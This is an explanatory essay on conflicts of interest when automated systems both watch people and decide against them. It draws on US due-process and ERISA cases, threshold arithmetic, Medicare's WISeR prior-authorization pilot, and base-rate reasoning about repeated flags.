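# Conflicts of interest when one AI system both surveils people and judges claims

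## Watching, accusing and deciding: the roles and why law tries to separate them

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes other people an impartial judgement also stands to gain by judging one way. Insurers, employers and benefit agencies use automated systems to record how people drive, work or claim, and some use the same systems, or linked ones, to decide against people based on those records. An automated system that does both jobs, or a set of systems that does them under one owner, is a combined system. The organisation that runs it often saves or earns money when the system finds fault, because it can then withhold a payout, drop a customer it thinks risky, or collect a penalty. Lawyers call this kind of conflict structural because it comes with the role, whatever the decider intends.

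An invented case shows the roles. Dana pays less for car insurance because a telematics device in her car sends her speed, braking and location to the insurer. One night the device stops sending data for eleven hours, then starts again in a town forty miles away. The insurer's software compares the gap with those left by drivers who unplugged their devices, and gives Dana a score of 0.83 for tampering. The company acts on any score above 0.80, so another program cancels her policy and sends her a letter. In fact, her car was towed to a garage after its battery died.

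This case involves five roles. The device collects evidence. The scoring software raises a flag, a signal that a case looks suspicious before anyone has decided it. The cancelling program turns the flag into a finding of fault (Dana tampered) and an adverse decision (Dana loses her cover). If she complains, somebody hears the appeal, perhaps an employee who sees the same score on the screen. Finally, somebody gains or loses money by the result. Here that is the insurer, which drops a customer it distrusts and avoids any claim she might have made next month. Criminal law divides the first four roles among police, prosecutors, trial judges and appeal judges, and tries to ensure that none of them has money at stake in the result.

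Organisations combine the roles to three degrees. In the first, a single model turns sensor data into a decision, with no separate flag that anyone could inspect. In the second, several models or programs do the separate jobs under one owner, as at Dana's insurer. In the third, an outside vendor does the watching or the scoring, and the party that gains from findings of fault pays the vendor. Many of the documented cases are of the second or third degree, and it would be a mistake to read them as the work of a single model. Michigan's unemployment agency ran fraud software over its own claim files. Plaintiffs in a suit against Cigna, a US health insurer, said it left decisions on medical necessity to its PxDx algorithm, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

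The scoring software can make two kinds of error. A wrongful finding, or false positive, is a finding of fault against someone who was not at fault, as happened to Dana. A missed case, or false negative, occurs when the system clears a driver who really did unplug the device. Lowering the threshold, which is 0.80 at Dana's insurer, catches more tamperers but also more people with flat batteries, and raising it does the reverse. How bad this trade-off is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all watched drivers who really tampered. If only a few in a thousand did, there are so many honest drivers that even a small error rate among them can produce more wrongful findings than correct ones. A missed case harms the insurer and a wrongful finding harms Dana, but only the insurer sets the threshold.

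### Nobody may judge their own cause

Lawyers worried about this arrangement centuries before software existed. Thomas Bonham, a doctor of medicine from Cambridge, practised in London in the early 1600s without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College's censors examined him, fined him and, when he kept practising, imprisoned him. He sued for false imprisonment and won. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), Coke, the chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, wrote that the censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties", because nobody ought to be a judge in his own cause. This was one of several reasons he gave. The censors gave sentence as judges, issued the summons as ministers and took half the forfeiture as parties.

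In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people. Ohio's Prohibition statutes let a village mayor try liquor cases without a jury from anywhere in the county, which in this case included Cincinnati. The state and the village split each fine equally. By ordinance, the village promised deputy marshals and detectives 15 per cent of the fine for securing the evidence, and the prosecuting attorney 10 per cent. The mayor kept his court costs on top of his salary, but only convicted defendants paid them. In under eight months of 1923, the court took more than $20,000 in fines, and Mayor Pugh made $696.35. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the ordinance, he replied that he would keep the "Liquor Court" going only if the village needed the money.

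Mayor Pugh convicted Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and earned $12 in costs for doing so. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Chief Justice Taft accepted that many mayors would not let $12 sway them, but wrote that a procedure violates due process whenever it offers a "possible temptation to the average man" as a judge to convict on less proof than the law requires. Tumey therefore had to show only what Pugh stood to gain, not that he was biased. As a second ground, Taft cited the mayor's responsibility for the village's finances. Ohio's lawyers had defended the division of fines as a proper way to stimulate enforcement where city authorities were failing at it, and it did have that effect. An appeal offered little protection, because a reviewing court could overturn the mayor's findings of fact only if the evidence clearly failed to support them.

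A scoring model has no salary, but a rule against judges with a financial stake in their verdicts may still matter to its owner, because an institution's budget can be enough to disqualify a judge. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court let a conviction stand because the mayor drew the same fixed salary whether he convicted or acquitted, had only judicial duties, and was too far removed from the city's financial policy for anyone to presume bias. But in *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Court disqualified a mayor who was responsible for village finances and whose court supplied a substantial part of village funds. Ward's right to a completely new trial in another court did not fix the problem, since he was entitled to an impartial judge "in the first instance".

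On that reasoning, Dana's case depends on whether the people who set the 0.80 threshold are also accountable for the insurer's losses. But she could not bring the argument to court in this form, because all three decisions rest on the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains states, not private companies.

### Investigating first and deciding afterwards

American constitutional law is much less strict when the decider has no money at stake. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical Examining Board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor with an abortion practice in Milwaukee, over allegations that included fee splitting and practising under another name. It held a closed investigative hearing, which Larkin's lawyer could attend but without cross-examining witnesses. The board then announced that it would hold a second, contested hearing to decide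 whether to suspend Larkin's licence. A district court stopped the second hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that combining investigation with adjudication "does not, without more, constitute a due process violation".

Justice White started from the presumption that adjudicators are honest and put the burden on the person who objects. He pointed out that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside at the trials. He treated deciders with a financial interest differently, because experience shows that the probability of bias in such cases is too high to tolerate. He also wrote that a substantial due process question would arise if the first view of the facts foreclosed a fair hearing later, "as a practical or legal matter", and that a court may always find the risk intolerable on special facts. He distinguished earlier cases about officials who review their own decisions,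 because when the law requires a review, someone other than the original decision-maker has to conduct it.

The argument does not fit Dana's insurer well. White relied on the charge and the verdict having "different bases and purposes". The charge needs only probable cause, while the verdict follows a hearing at which the accused has presented evidence. Dana had no such hearing between the flag and the cancellation. One program produced a number and another compared it with 0.80. White's presumption concerned administrators of "conscience and intellectual discipline", who can change their minds after seeing a fuller record, and it is hard to see what it would apply to here.

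Courts are also stricter when the same person, not just the same institution, does both jobs. White had to distinguish *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a judge sat as a one-man grand jury, charged two of his own witnesses with contempt, and then tried and convicted them. The Supreme Court found that this denied them due process. It relied on *Murchison* again in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, where a state supreme court justice ruled on the case of a man whose death sentence he had personally helped to pursue as a prosecutor. The Court held that "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" creates an impermissible risk of actual bias, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS* (2016). For institutions, *Withrow* has remained the accepted view for decades, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*.

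Congress had by then gone further than the Constitution requires. In a 1950 deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that having one person act as both prosecutor and judge was one of the main evils the Administrative Procedure Act was meant to reduce. Under section 554(d) of the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case for a federal agency may not take part in deciding it, or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The employee who presides over the evidence may not work under the investigators' supervision or consult anyone privately about a disputed fact. The agency itself may still investigate, accuse and decide, but the Act requires what the court in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* called an "internal separation" between its staff.

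This rule has wide gaps. It covers only formal federal hearings that a statute requires an agency to decide on the record. Even there, it does not apply to initial licences, to the rates that public utilities and carriers charge, or to the agency's own heads, who may approve a complaint and later rule on it. Section 554 also leaves out most disputes over the selection or tenure of an employee, and proceedings in which the decision rests "solely on inspections, tests, or elections". That last exclusion dates from a time when inspectors did the testing. An agency might now argue that it covers a device's reading, which would remove the separation rule in the cases where the machine had done the most.

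### An insurer that judges the claims it pays

In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Company v. Glenn* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a conflict of interest at a private insurer. MetLife administered and insured the long-term disability plan of the retailer Sears, so it had discretion to decide which claims were valid and paid the valid ones itself. Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee, had severe dilated cardiomyopathy, a heart condition that causes fatigue and breathlessness. She claimed benefits in June 2000, and MetLife granted her the plan's first 24 months of benefits because she could not do her own job.

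MetLife also sent her to a law firm that would help her claim federal Social Security disability benefits, some of which MetLife could recover. In April 2002 an administrative law judge found that she could not do any job existing in significant numbers in the national economy, and the Social Security Administration awarded her payments backdated to 2000. Three-quarters of the backdated money went to MetLife and the rest to the lawyers. To keep receiving plan benefits after the 24 months ended, Glenn had to show that she could not do any gainful work for which she was reasonably qualified, much the same standard she had just met. MetLife had profited from the finding that she could not work, but it now decided that she could do full-time sedentary work and refused her further benefits, a decision from which it also stood to profit.

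Glenn sued under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefit plans. The Court held that an administrator that both evaluates and pays claims has a conflict of interest. Justice Breyer thought this obvious for an employer that funds its own plan, since it keeps every dollar it refuses to pay. He found that insurers have a conflict too, though he conceded MetLife's point that they differ from employers. An insurer sets its fee to cover expected payouts, so a single claim costs it less directly, and customers and regulators may punish it for handling claims badly. But an employer buys this insurance for other people, Breyer reasoned, and may care more about low rates than about accurate claims handling, so the employer's own conflict "may extend to its selection of an insurance company". ERISA also requires administrators to act solely in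 the interests of the plan's members.

Where a plan gives its administrator discretion, a judge asks only whether the administrator abused it. The conflict is one factor in the answer, and can break a tie when the others are closely balanced. It weighs more if the insurer has a history of biased claims handling, and less, "perhaps to the vanishing point", if the insurer has taken active steps against bias. Breyer's two examples were walling off claims staff from the people who look after the firm's finances, and running management checks that penalise inaccurate decisions whichever side the inaccuracy helps. In support he cited, among other things, an article on information walls in banks and a brief from an insurers' association. Neither measures how many wrongful denials such steps prevent, and whether a wall changes decisions is a question for experiments. Chief Justice Roberts joined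 the opinion except for this part about weight.

Glenn won because she could show more than a conflict of interest. MetLife had ignored the Social Security finding that it had encouraged her to seek, relied on one favourable medical report over more detailed unfavourable ones, and failed to give its own experts all the evidence. A claimant who can show only the conflict has a weaker case, as rulings from 2026 confirm. In *Wallace v. Hartford Life and Accident Insurance Company* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the insurer had a structural conflict but gave it "little weight" because the insurer had arranged an independent medical examination and outside reviews.

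Another panel of the same court voted two to one to uphold Blue Shield of California's refusal to pay for a teenager's residential mental health care. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Administrator's Denial of Residential Mental Health Benefits Under ERISA* (2026) reports that the majority put the burden on the family to show that the outside reviewer depended on the insurer financially, or that the insurer had a history of bias. The family had no such evidence, and the proof that would give the conflict weight is mostly in the insurer's own files. Even a history of bias may not be enough. Saul Ewing's *The Friday Five* (2026) reports a ruling for the insurer Unum in which the claimant cited "past unfair claim practices" but no procedural fault in the case at hand.

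*Glenn* has two further limits. It interprets a statute on employee benefit plans, so Dana, who has a private car policy, cannot rely on it directly. And its test applies only when one body both decides and pays, so an organisation can avoid it by hiring another body to decide, which is the third degree of combination. In the Ninth Circuit's *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026), Cigna judged a request for spinal disc surgery while the employer, Morgan Stanley, funded the plan. The court found no conflict because Cigna did not pay the benefits. Breyer's remark about employers choosing insurers for their low rates might have supported a different result, but the panel did not take it up. The patient still won a fresh decision because Cigna had repeated the same short statement in each denial letter and relied on an internal policy instead of the plan's own terms.

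### What combining the roles has in its favour

The most practical argument for keeping the roles together is the volume of decisions. In *Glenn*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an estimate that 1.9 million members of ERISA plans have health claims denied each year, compared with 257,507 civil cases of all kinds filed in the federal courts in 2007. Courts could rehear only a small fraction of those denials, and having someone independent make each initial decision would take time and cost money that comes out of premiums or benefits. Most claimants are presumably entitled to what they ask for, and they do better with a system that checks the record and pays the same day than with one that passes a file between three offices.

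In *Withrow*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the Social Security disability system, in which an examiner both develops the facts of a claim and decides it. The Court had earlier refused to condemn this practice, saying the objection "assumes too much and would bring down too many procedures". The Court relied on the experience of a large bureaucracy that seemed to work well, not on a count of errors. Because those examiners had no stake in denying claims, the example supports combining investigation with decision, but it doesn't support letting whoever pays a claim decide it.

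Separating the roles can filter out bias, but it can also lose information, because whoever gathered the evidence usually understands it better. The engineers who run Dana's device may know that it drops out when a battery fails, and an outside adjudicator with a one-page summary may not. Similarly, in *Glenn*, the experts MetLife hired were separate from the claims staff and worked from an incomplete set of medical reports.

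Finally, a recording can clear people. Dana's device may have logged the voltage dropping for an hour before it went silent, and the car covering forty miles with its engine off. Without the device, she would have only her word and a garage receipt. But the scoring software checked for tampering and didn't use the voltage readings, and only Dana has a reason to go through the log, which is stored on the insurer's servers.

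## Who gains when fault is found

Suppose Dana crashes while her policy is still in force and claims $10,000 for the damage. The insurer's software compares her crash data with data from staged collisions and estimates the probability that her claim is invalid. Somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the insurer refuses to pay, and the best threshold depends on whose losses count.

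A neutral judge counts everyone's. Let p be the probability that the claim is invalid, W the harm of a wrongful finding and M the harm of a missed case. Refusing the claim does harm only if Dana is honest, so the expected harm is (1 − p)W. Paying does harm only if she is cheating, so the expected harm is pM. Refusal is the better choice when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + M)

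If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If refusing an honest driver is nine times as bad as paying a dishonest one, it rises to 0.9. The formula can also show how a given threshold weighs the two errors. Dana's insurer cancels policies at a tampering score above 0.80, which would suit a judge who thought a wrongful cancellation four times as bad as a missed tamperer, provided that 80 in every 100 drivers with that score had tampered. But nobody made the insurer compare the two errors this way, and its own finances favor a different threshold.

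### A payer that counts only its own costs

Paying Dana costs the insurer B, the amount of the claim, whether or not she is honest. A neutral judge would not count the payment of a valid claim as a loss at all, since the money goes to the person it belongs to. Refusing an invalid claim costs the insurer nothing. Refusing a valid one costs it something only if Dana challenges the refusal and wins, in which case it pays B plus an extra amount k for legal fees, interest and any damages. If a is the chance of a successful challenge, refusing a valid claim costs a(B + k) on average. The claim is valid with probability 1 − p, so refusal is cheaper for the insurer whenever:

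(1 − p) × a(B + k) < B

The harm to Dana has dropped out, except for whatever part of it she can recover through k.

Suppose a claim is worth $10,000, losing a challenge costs the insurer a further $5,000, and a wrongly refused claimant has a 5 per cent chance of challenging the decision and winning. Even if the insurer is certain that Dana's claim is valid, refusing it costs $750 on average (5 per cent of $15,000), while paying it costs $10,000. Any doubt about her honesty lowers the expected cost of refusal further, to $375 if the insurer thinks the claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid. With these figures, the insurer would save most by refusing every claim. An accurate fraud score would have no financial use because no score could change the decision, though the insurer might still want the software to provide a reason for the refusal letter.

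The insurer would do better by paying a claim it knew to be valid if enough wrongly refused claimants challenged and won, or if k were large enough. With k at $5,000, more than two-thirds of them would have to challenge and win. If only 5 per cent did, k would have to exceed $190,000, or 19 times the claim. At that rate, raising the insurer's threshold to 0.80 would take a k of $990,000.

The sum omits the staff time spent on unsuccessful challenges, which makes refusal more expensive, and the interest the insurer earns on money it pays late, which makes refusal cheaper. Some payers can also impose penalties, so a finding of fault can bring in money as well as save it. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, imposed penalties that went into a fund of its own.

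### What holds real insurers back

Insurers don't refuse every claim. Many US health plans require doctors to get the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before giving a treatment. In 2025 insurers denied between 2 and 25 per cent of these requests, according to an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Even the highest rate is far below what the simple calculation would imply, so other costs must matter to insurers.

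One restraint is lost business. A driver whose insurer refuses an honest claim may leave and warn her friends, which costs the insurer money even if she never challenges the decision. In the example, refusing a valid claim saves $9,250, so the insurer comes out behind only if it loses more than that in future profit. Dana's own premiums are unlikely to yield so much, but a reputation for refusing honest claims could cost far more. This restraint is weak when the person claiming did not choose the insurer, as Justice Breyer noted of employers who buy cover for their staff. It is absent when the payer is a benefit agency and the claimant has nowhere else to go.

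Regulators can examine an insurer's files, fine it or threaten its licence. They can see patterns across thousands of claims that no single claimant could show, so they can make a practice of refusing claims expensive even when each refusal costs the insurer little. But they often start from complaints, and people who give up after the first refusal letter seldom complain.

In many US states, a policyholder can sue for bad faith when an insurer unreasonably refuses a valid claim, and can recover more than the claim itself, sometimes including punitive damages. This raises k, which has to rise so far because, when only one wrongly refused claimant in twenty wins, the damages in that case have to make up for the other nineteen. However, federal law largely displaces such suits for employee benefit plans, so someone in Wanda Glenn's position can generally win the benefits she was owed and perhaps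 her legal fees, but not punitive damages. The insurer is also liable only if it acted unreasonably, which may be harder to prove when the insurer can produce a fraud score.

### A fee for each refusal

The restraints on insurers make it hard to isolate the effect of the financial incentive. A US government pilot shows it more clearly, because the contract explicitly rewards refusals. In its traditional form, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays doctors for each service and has rarely required them to get permission first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test runs until the end of 2031. One company in each state reviews requests for procedures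 such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy. Most of the companies are technology firms, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

The companies in the WISeR pilot judge requests using the medical records that doctors send them, and do not track anyone's behaviour. The pilot therefore involves only the part of the conflict that comes from how the companies are paid.

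Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask the WISeR company for approval in advance. If the company refuses (a "non-affirmation") and the doctor goes ahead anyway, Medicare will deny the bill. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, they must wait while the same company reviews the bill. Regional contractors still process the claims, but they have to follow the company's decision. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies. CMS pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending that their refusals avert, whereas it pays the regional contractors for what their reviews cost, whichever way they decide.

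A company earns nothing for an approval. CMS writes in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that companies "will only be compensated if they reduce wasteful, inappropriate care". Mayor Pugh of North College Hill had much the same terms, since he collected his costs only from the defendants he convicted. The companies' decisions are easier to reverse than his were, but their pay also depends on what they decide.

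Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the fee for each qualifying refusal has four terms, starting with a regional benchmark. When a company refuses a request in advance, no bill exists, so CMS estimates what the refusal saved. It takes the past year's paid claims for that procedure in the state, adjusts them to current prices, leaves out the patients' share, and averages what Medicare spent on each encounter, including most of the other items on the bill. The fee therefore depends on the average price of the procedure and not on how doubtful the particular request was.

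The remaining terms reduce the benchmark. The WISeR discount subtracts savings that the regional contractors' reviews and audits were already producing before the pilot. The payment rate is the company's share of what is left. The quality multiplier then lowers the fee if the company's decisions are inaccurate or late. When the company reviews a bill after treatment, the amount Medicare would have paid replaces the benchmark, and the other terms apply the same way.

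In a hypothetical case with a benchmark of $1,000, a discount of 10 per cent, a payment rate of 15 per cent and no quality reduction, the company earns $135 from a refusal.

### The safeguards

CMS has attached several conditions to the fee. An appropriately licensed clinician must confirm every refusal, while software alone may approve a request. Refusals therefore take longer and cost more than approvals, which counters the incentive the fee creates. But the clinician works for, or on behalf of, the company that earns the $135, and usually sees the request after the software has processed it.

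A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request and the company refuses it. It earns nothing if it approves the request on resubmission or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal, and CMS can take back a fee it has already paid. The company also pays to process every resubmission. CMS argues that this gives the company a reason to decide accurately the first time.

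The company's incentive depends on how many doctors try again. Suppose that each resubmission costs the company $45 to process, and that a valid request always succeeds on the second attempt. A wrongful refusal then earns the company $135 if the doctor gives up and loses it $45 if the doctor resubmits. The company breaks even if 75 per cent of doctors resubmit. If fewer do, refusing valid requests is profitable, at least until the refusals are discovered in an audit. The actual break-even point depends on the fees and costs involved, but the safeguard always relies on doctors resubmitting requests that were wrongly refused.

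CMS's guide also treats a request that arrives more than 120 days after the first decision as a new one for payment purposes. On that wording, if a doctor gives up, tries again five months later and wins, the fee for the original refusal still stands. A second refusal could earn a second fee.

Appeals have a different weakness, because a patient can appeal only against a denied claim, and a claim exists only after treatment. A patient whose doctor's request is refused in advance must either keep resubmitting it or have the procedure, risk having to pay for it, and then appeal. Patients who go without treatment never appear in the appeal figures, and the company keeps its fee. In the payer's sum, *a* is small because so few wrongful refusals can be challenged.

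CMS has also introduced exemptions for doctors who submit at least ten requests and have at least 90 per cent of them approved. These doctors can skip the reviews for a year or more. This spares careful doctors the paperwork and costs the company little, since it was refusing few of their requests. But the company's own decisions determine who reaches 90 per cent, so if it refuses too often, it also keeps more doctors under review.

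### What the first months looked like

Much of what outsiders know about how the pilot runs comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR. In September, it published about 1,000 pages of them with an account by Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

A reporting guide gives the size of the quality multiplier, and EFF found that low scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. The reduction applies to all of the company's fees for the period, but a company that took the full 10 per cent cut could make up the money with about 11 per cent more paid refusals. CMS's power to withhold payment altogether or expel a company from the pilot is the stronger deterrent, but it depends on the agency finding the errors and being willing to act.

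The status reports show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months. One, Virtix Health, which handles Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

Other records complicate the view that companies refuse whatever they can. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It earned nothing from approvals, but it could not produce any other decisions on time. Doctors in Ohio still complained of long waits, and one described patients crying in pain. Across the pilot, according to the records, many answers arrived after the 72-hour limit, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

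CMS had noticed some of this itself. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent doctors and patients no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following CMS guidance, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments over a late web portal. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

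A delay earns no fee, so most of these failures look more like the result of a rushed launch than a response to the payment formula. But a quick denial counts as timely and may earn a fee. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a background paper that makes the case for repeal, companies often meet the deadline by issuing an initial denial, which forces the doctor to start again.

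### Why the denial rate settles little

A company can refuse more than half of all requests without being wrong about many of them. Its refusal rate can't safely be compared with the 2 to 25 per cent that private insurers reported, because their figures cover a wide range of care, while CMS picked the WISeR procedures because it suspected that doctors were overusing them. If 600 of every 1,000 requests fail to meet Medicare's rules, a perfect reviewer would refuse 600, and a reviewer who refused only 100 could be wrong about all 100.

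It is also unclear which refusals count as wrong. The rules let a company refuse a request because of a technical error or missing paperwork, and doctors new to the process probably made many such mistakes in the first three months. Such a refusal may follow the rules and still keep a patient from a treatment she needs and Medicare covers. Showing that Virtix refused valid requests would require clinicians with no stake in the answer to re-review a random sample of its decisions. CMS says it audits the companies to check their accuracy, and the results would be much better evidence of it than the denial rate is.

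### The agency's case

CMS defends WISeR partly by pointing to doctors' own conflict of interest. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they gain by providing more services, including some that do no good. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites estimates that about a quarter of US health spending is wasteful, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary procedures also expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection. If Medicare pays whatever doctors bill, it also makes errors, which harm patients and cost taxpayers money.

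This is a good argument for having someone check doctors' requests, but a weaker one for paying the checker for each refusal. A doctor's request needs someone else's agreement before any money is paid, whereas the company's refusal takes effect unless someone overturns it. Giving the decider the opposite bias produces a neutral decision only if the two biases happen to cancel out.

The evidence CMS cites has a similar limit, because it comes from schemes that paid reviewers no fee for each refusal. Under Medicare's existing arrangements, regional contractors review prior authorization requests and CMS pays them for their costs. One earlier scheme required prior authorization for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, and an evaluation found that it did not increase emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. Another covered outpatient procedures such as eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin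 injections, and contributed to a fall in Medicare's spending on them, from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. These results suggest that prior authorization can save money without obvious harm.

CMS also stresses fraud, often citing skin substitutes, which are costly products for chronic wounds. These account for the vast majority of spending on the WISeR services, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, though that spending grew mostly because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not change. Most patients affected by the pilot are seeking other services. In Washington, skin substitutes made up under 1 per cent of requests, according to the Senate paper. The share may be higher elsewhere, because the pilot covers these products only in states with a local Medicare rule on them.

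### What happened to the care

In June, Democrats in Congress wrote to CMS asking for more data on the pilot, Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. The first evidence on its effects came in October from university researchers, not CMS. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a national database of health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other WISeR services by about 20 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

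As a check, the researchers looked at services that CMS had planned to include but never did. Use of these services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot itself caused the drop. The check is imperfect because the raw figures show a small gap in the same direction. Use fell by 2 per cent in the pilot states and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere, according to figures reproduced in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026).

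The effect also weakened between the first and second quarters. The reduction in injections shrank from about 21 per cent to 9 per cent, and the reduction in other services from 21 to 18 per cent. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted to see, or the companies may have fixed their early faults. Some patients missing from the early figures may also have had their injections later. Neprash said the study could not yet show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary", according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

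The study also cannot isolate the effect of the fee, because it had no group of states in which reviewers did the same work for a flat payment. Some of the drop may have come from doctors who stopped submitting requests. That saves Medicare money but earns the companies nothing, since their fees depend on refusing requests. A company that taught every doctor in its state to request only covered care would have done what CMS hoped for but earned no fees.

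### The fight in Congress

In its May 2026 decision, GAO found that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned that the change of decision-maker, the new technology and the way CMS pays the companies could affect which claims Medicare approves. It did not find that the companies were refusing valid requests, and it called the ultimate effects on decisions unclear. The decision gave opponents a way to attack the pilot, because Congress can cancel such a rule by resolution.

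The attempt failed in July, when the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a repeal resolution from Ron Wyden, a Democrat. The vote followed party lines, Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or similar programs in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, Hanson reported, and the stopgap law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats, whose House task force on health costs has recommended ending the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3.

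## How weak signals add up to an accusation

A company in the WISeR pilot earns more when it refuses more, but a high number of wrongful findings doesn't prove that anyone wanted them. An organisation with nothing to gain would produce them too if it watched enough people for long enough and acted on every suspicious reading.

Suppose Dana's insurer has devices in 10,000 cars, and 100 of the drivers (1 per cent) tamper with them. Its detector catches 95 per cent of tamperers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest drivers. It therefore flags 95 tamperers and 198 of the 9,900 honest drivers, so only about a third of the 293 flags are correct.

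The same result follows from the odds. Before any flag, the odds that a given driver tampers are 1 to 99. The detector flags 95 per cent of tamperers and 2 per cent of honest drivers, a ratio of 47.5, so a flag multiplies the odds by 47.5 to about 0.48 to 1, a probability of 0.32. Statisticians call this multiplier a likelihood ratio, and it measures the strength of the evidence regardless of the base rate.

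A flag like this is a good reason to ask Dana for her garage receipt, but not to cancel her policy, unless missing a tamperer is more than twice as bad as wrongly cancelling a policy. The same detector's flags would be right 84 per cent of the time if one driver in ten tampered, and under 5 per cent of the time if one in a thousand did. An insurer that knows only its detector's error rates can't tell which of these cases it is in.

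### Checking every month

Telematics devices record continuously, so the insurer can repeat its check. If it checks every month, and each check has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest driver, her chance of getting through the year without a flag is 0.98^12, or 78.5 per cent. The other 21.5 per cent of honest drivers, about 2,130 people, get at least one flag. Even if the insurer also catches all 100 tamperers, they make up fewer than 5 per cent of the people it has flagged by December.

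Real errors are rarely independent. If a loose connector causes the false alarms, the same 198 drivers may set off the detector every month while nobody else does. Fewer people are wrongly flagged than if the errors were independent, but each of them has twelve flags on file after a year. That looks like overwhelming proof, but because the twelve flags share one cause, they are little stronger as evidence than a single flag.

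If the errors were independent, the insurer could protect honest drivers by waiting for a second flag, since only 2.3 per cent of them would get two or more in twelve monthly checks. But if the insurer later switched to weekly checks and kept the two-flag rule, 28 per cent would get at least two flags in a year, so two flags would be much weaker evidence.

### Two accusers out of three, or out of six

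Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, works out this problem for systems that combine many sources. Many of them put all the documents into one prompt and ask a language model for a conclusion. Wu, who works at the software company Atlassian, argues that this mixes two jobs, reading each source and combining the readings. In his design, a reader takes each source separately and returns its conclusion, how reliable the reading is, the reasons, and where the evidence came from. A fixed formula then combines the results. People can trace each accusation to its source, and the formula can return no conclusion at all, whereas a language model asked for a conclusion tends to supply one. The design divides the steps of reasoning but does not separate functions, since one insurer could own both steps.

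The trouble arises when the formula simply adds up suspicious signals and accuses anyone whose total passes a fixed threshold. In Wu's example, 20 per cent of people are at fault, so the starting odds are 1 to 4. Each source accuses 90 per cent of the people at fault and 20 per cent of the others. An accusation therefore multiplies the odds by 4.5 (90 divided by 20). A check that finds nothing divides them by 8, because that happens with 80 per cent of innocent people and 10 per cent of those at fault.

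If two out of three sources accuse someone, the odds are 0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63, a probability near 0.39. If two out of six do, each of the four silent sources divides the odds by 8, and the probability is about 0.001. A rule that counts accusations gives both people a score of two.

| Sources that check the person | Probability of fault if exactly two accuse | Chance that an innocent person gets two or more accusations |
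|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 26% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 34% |

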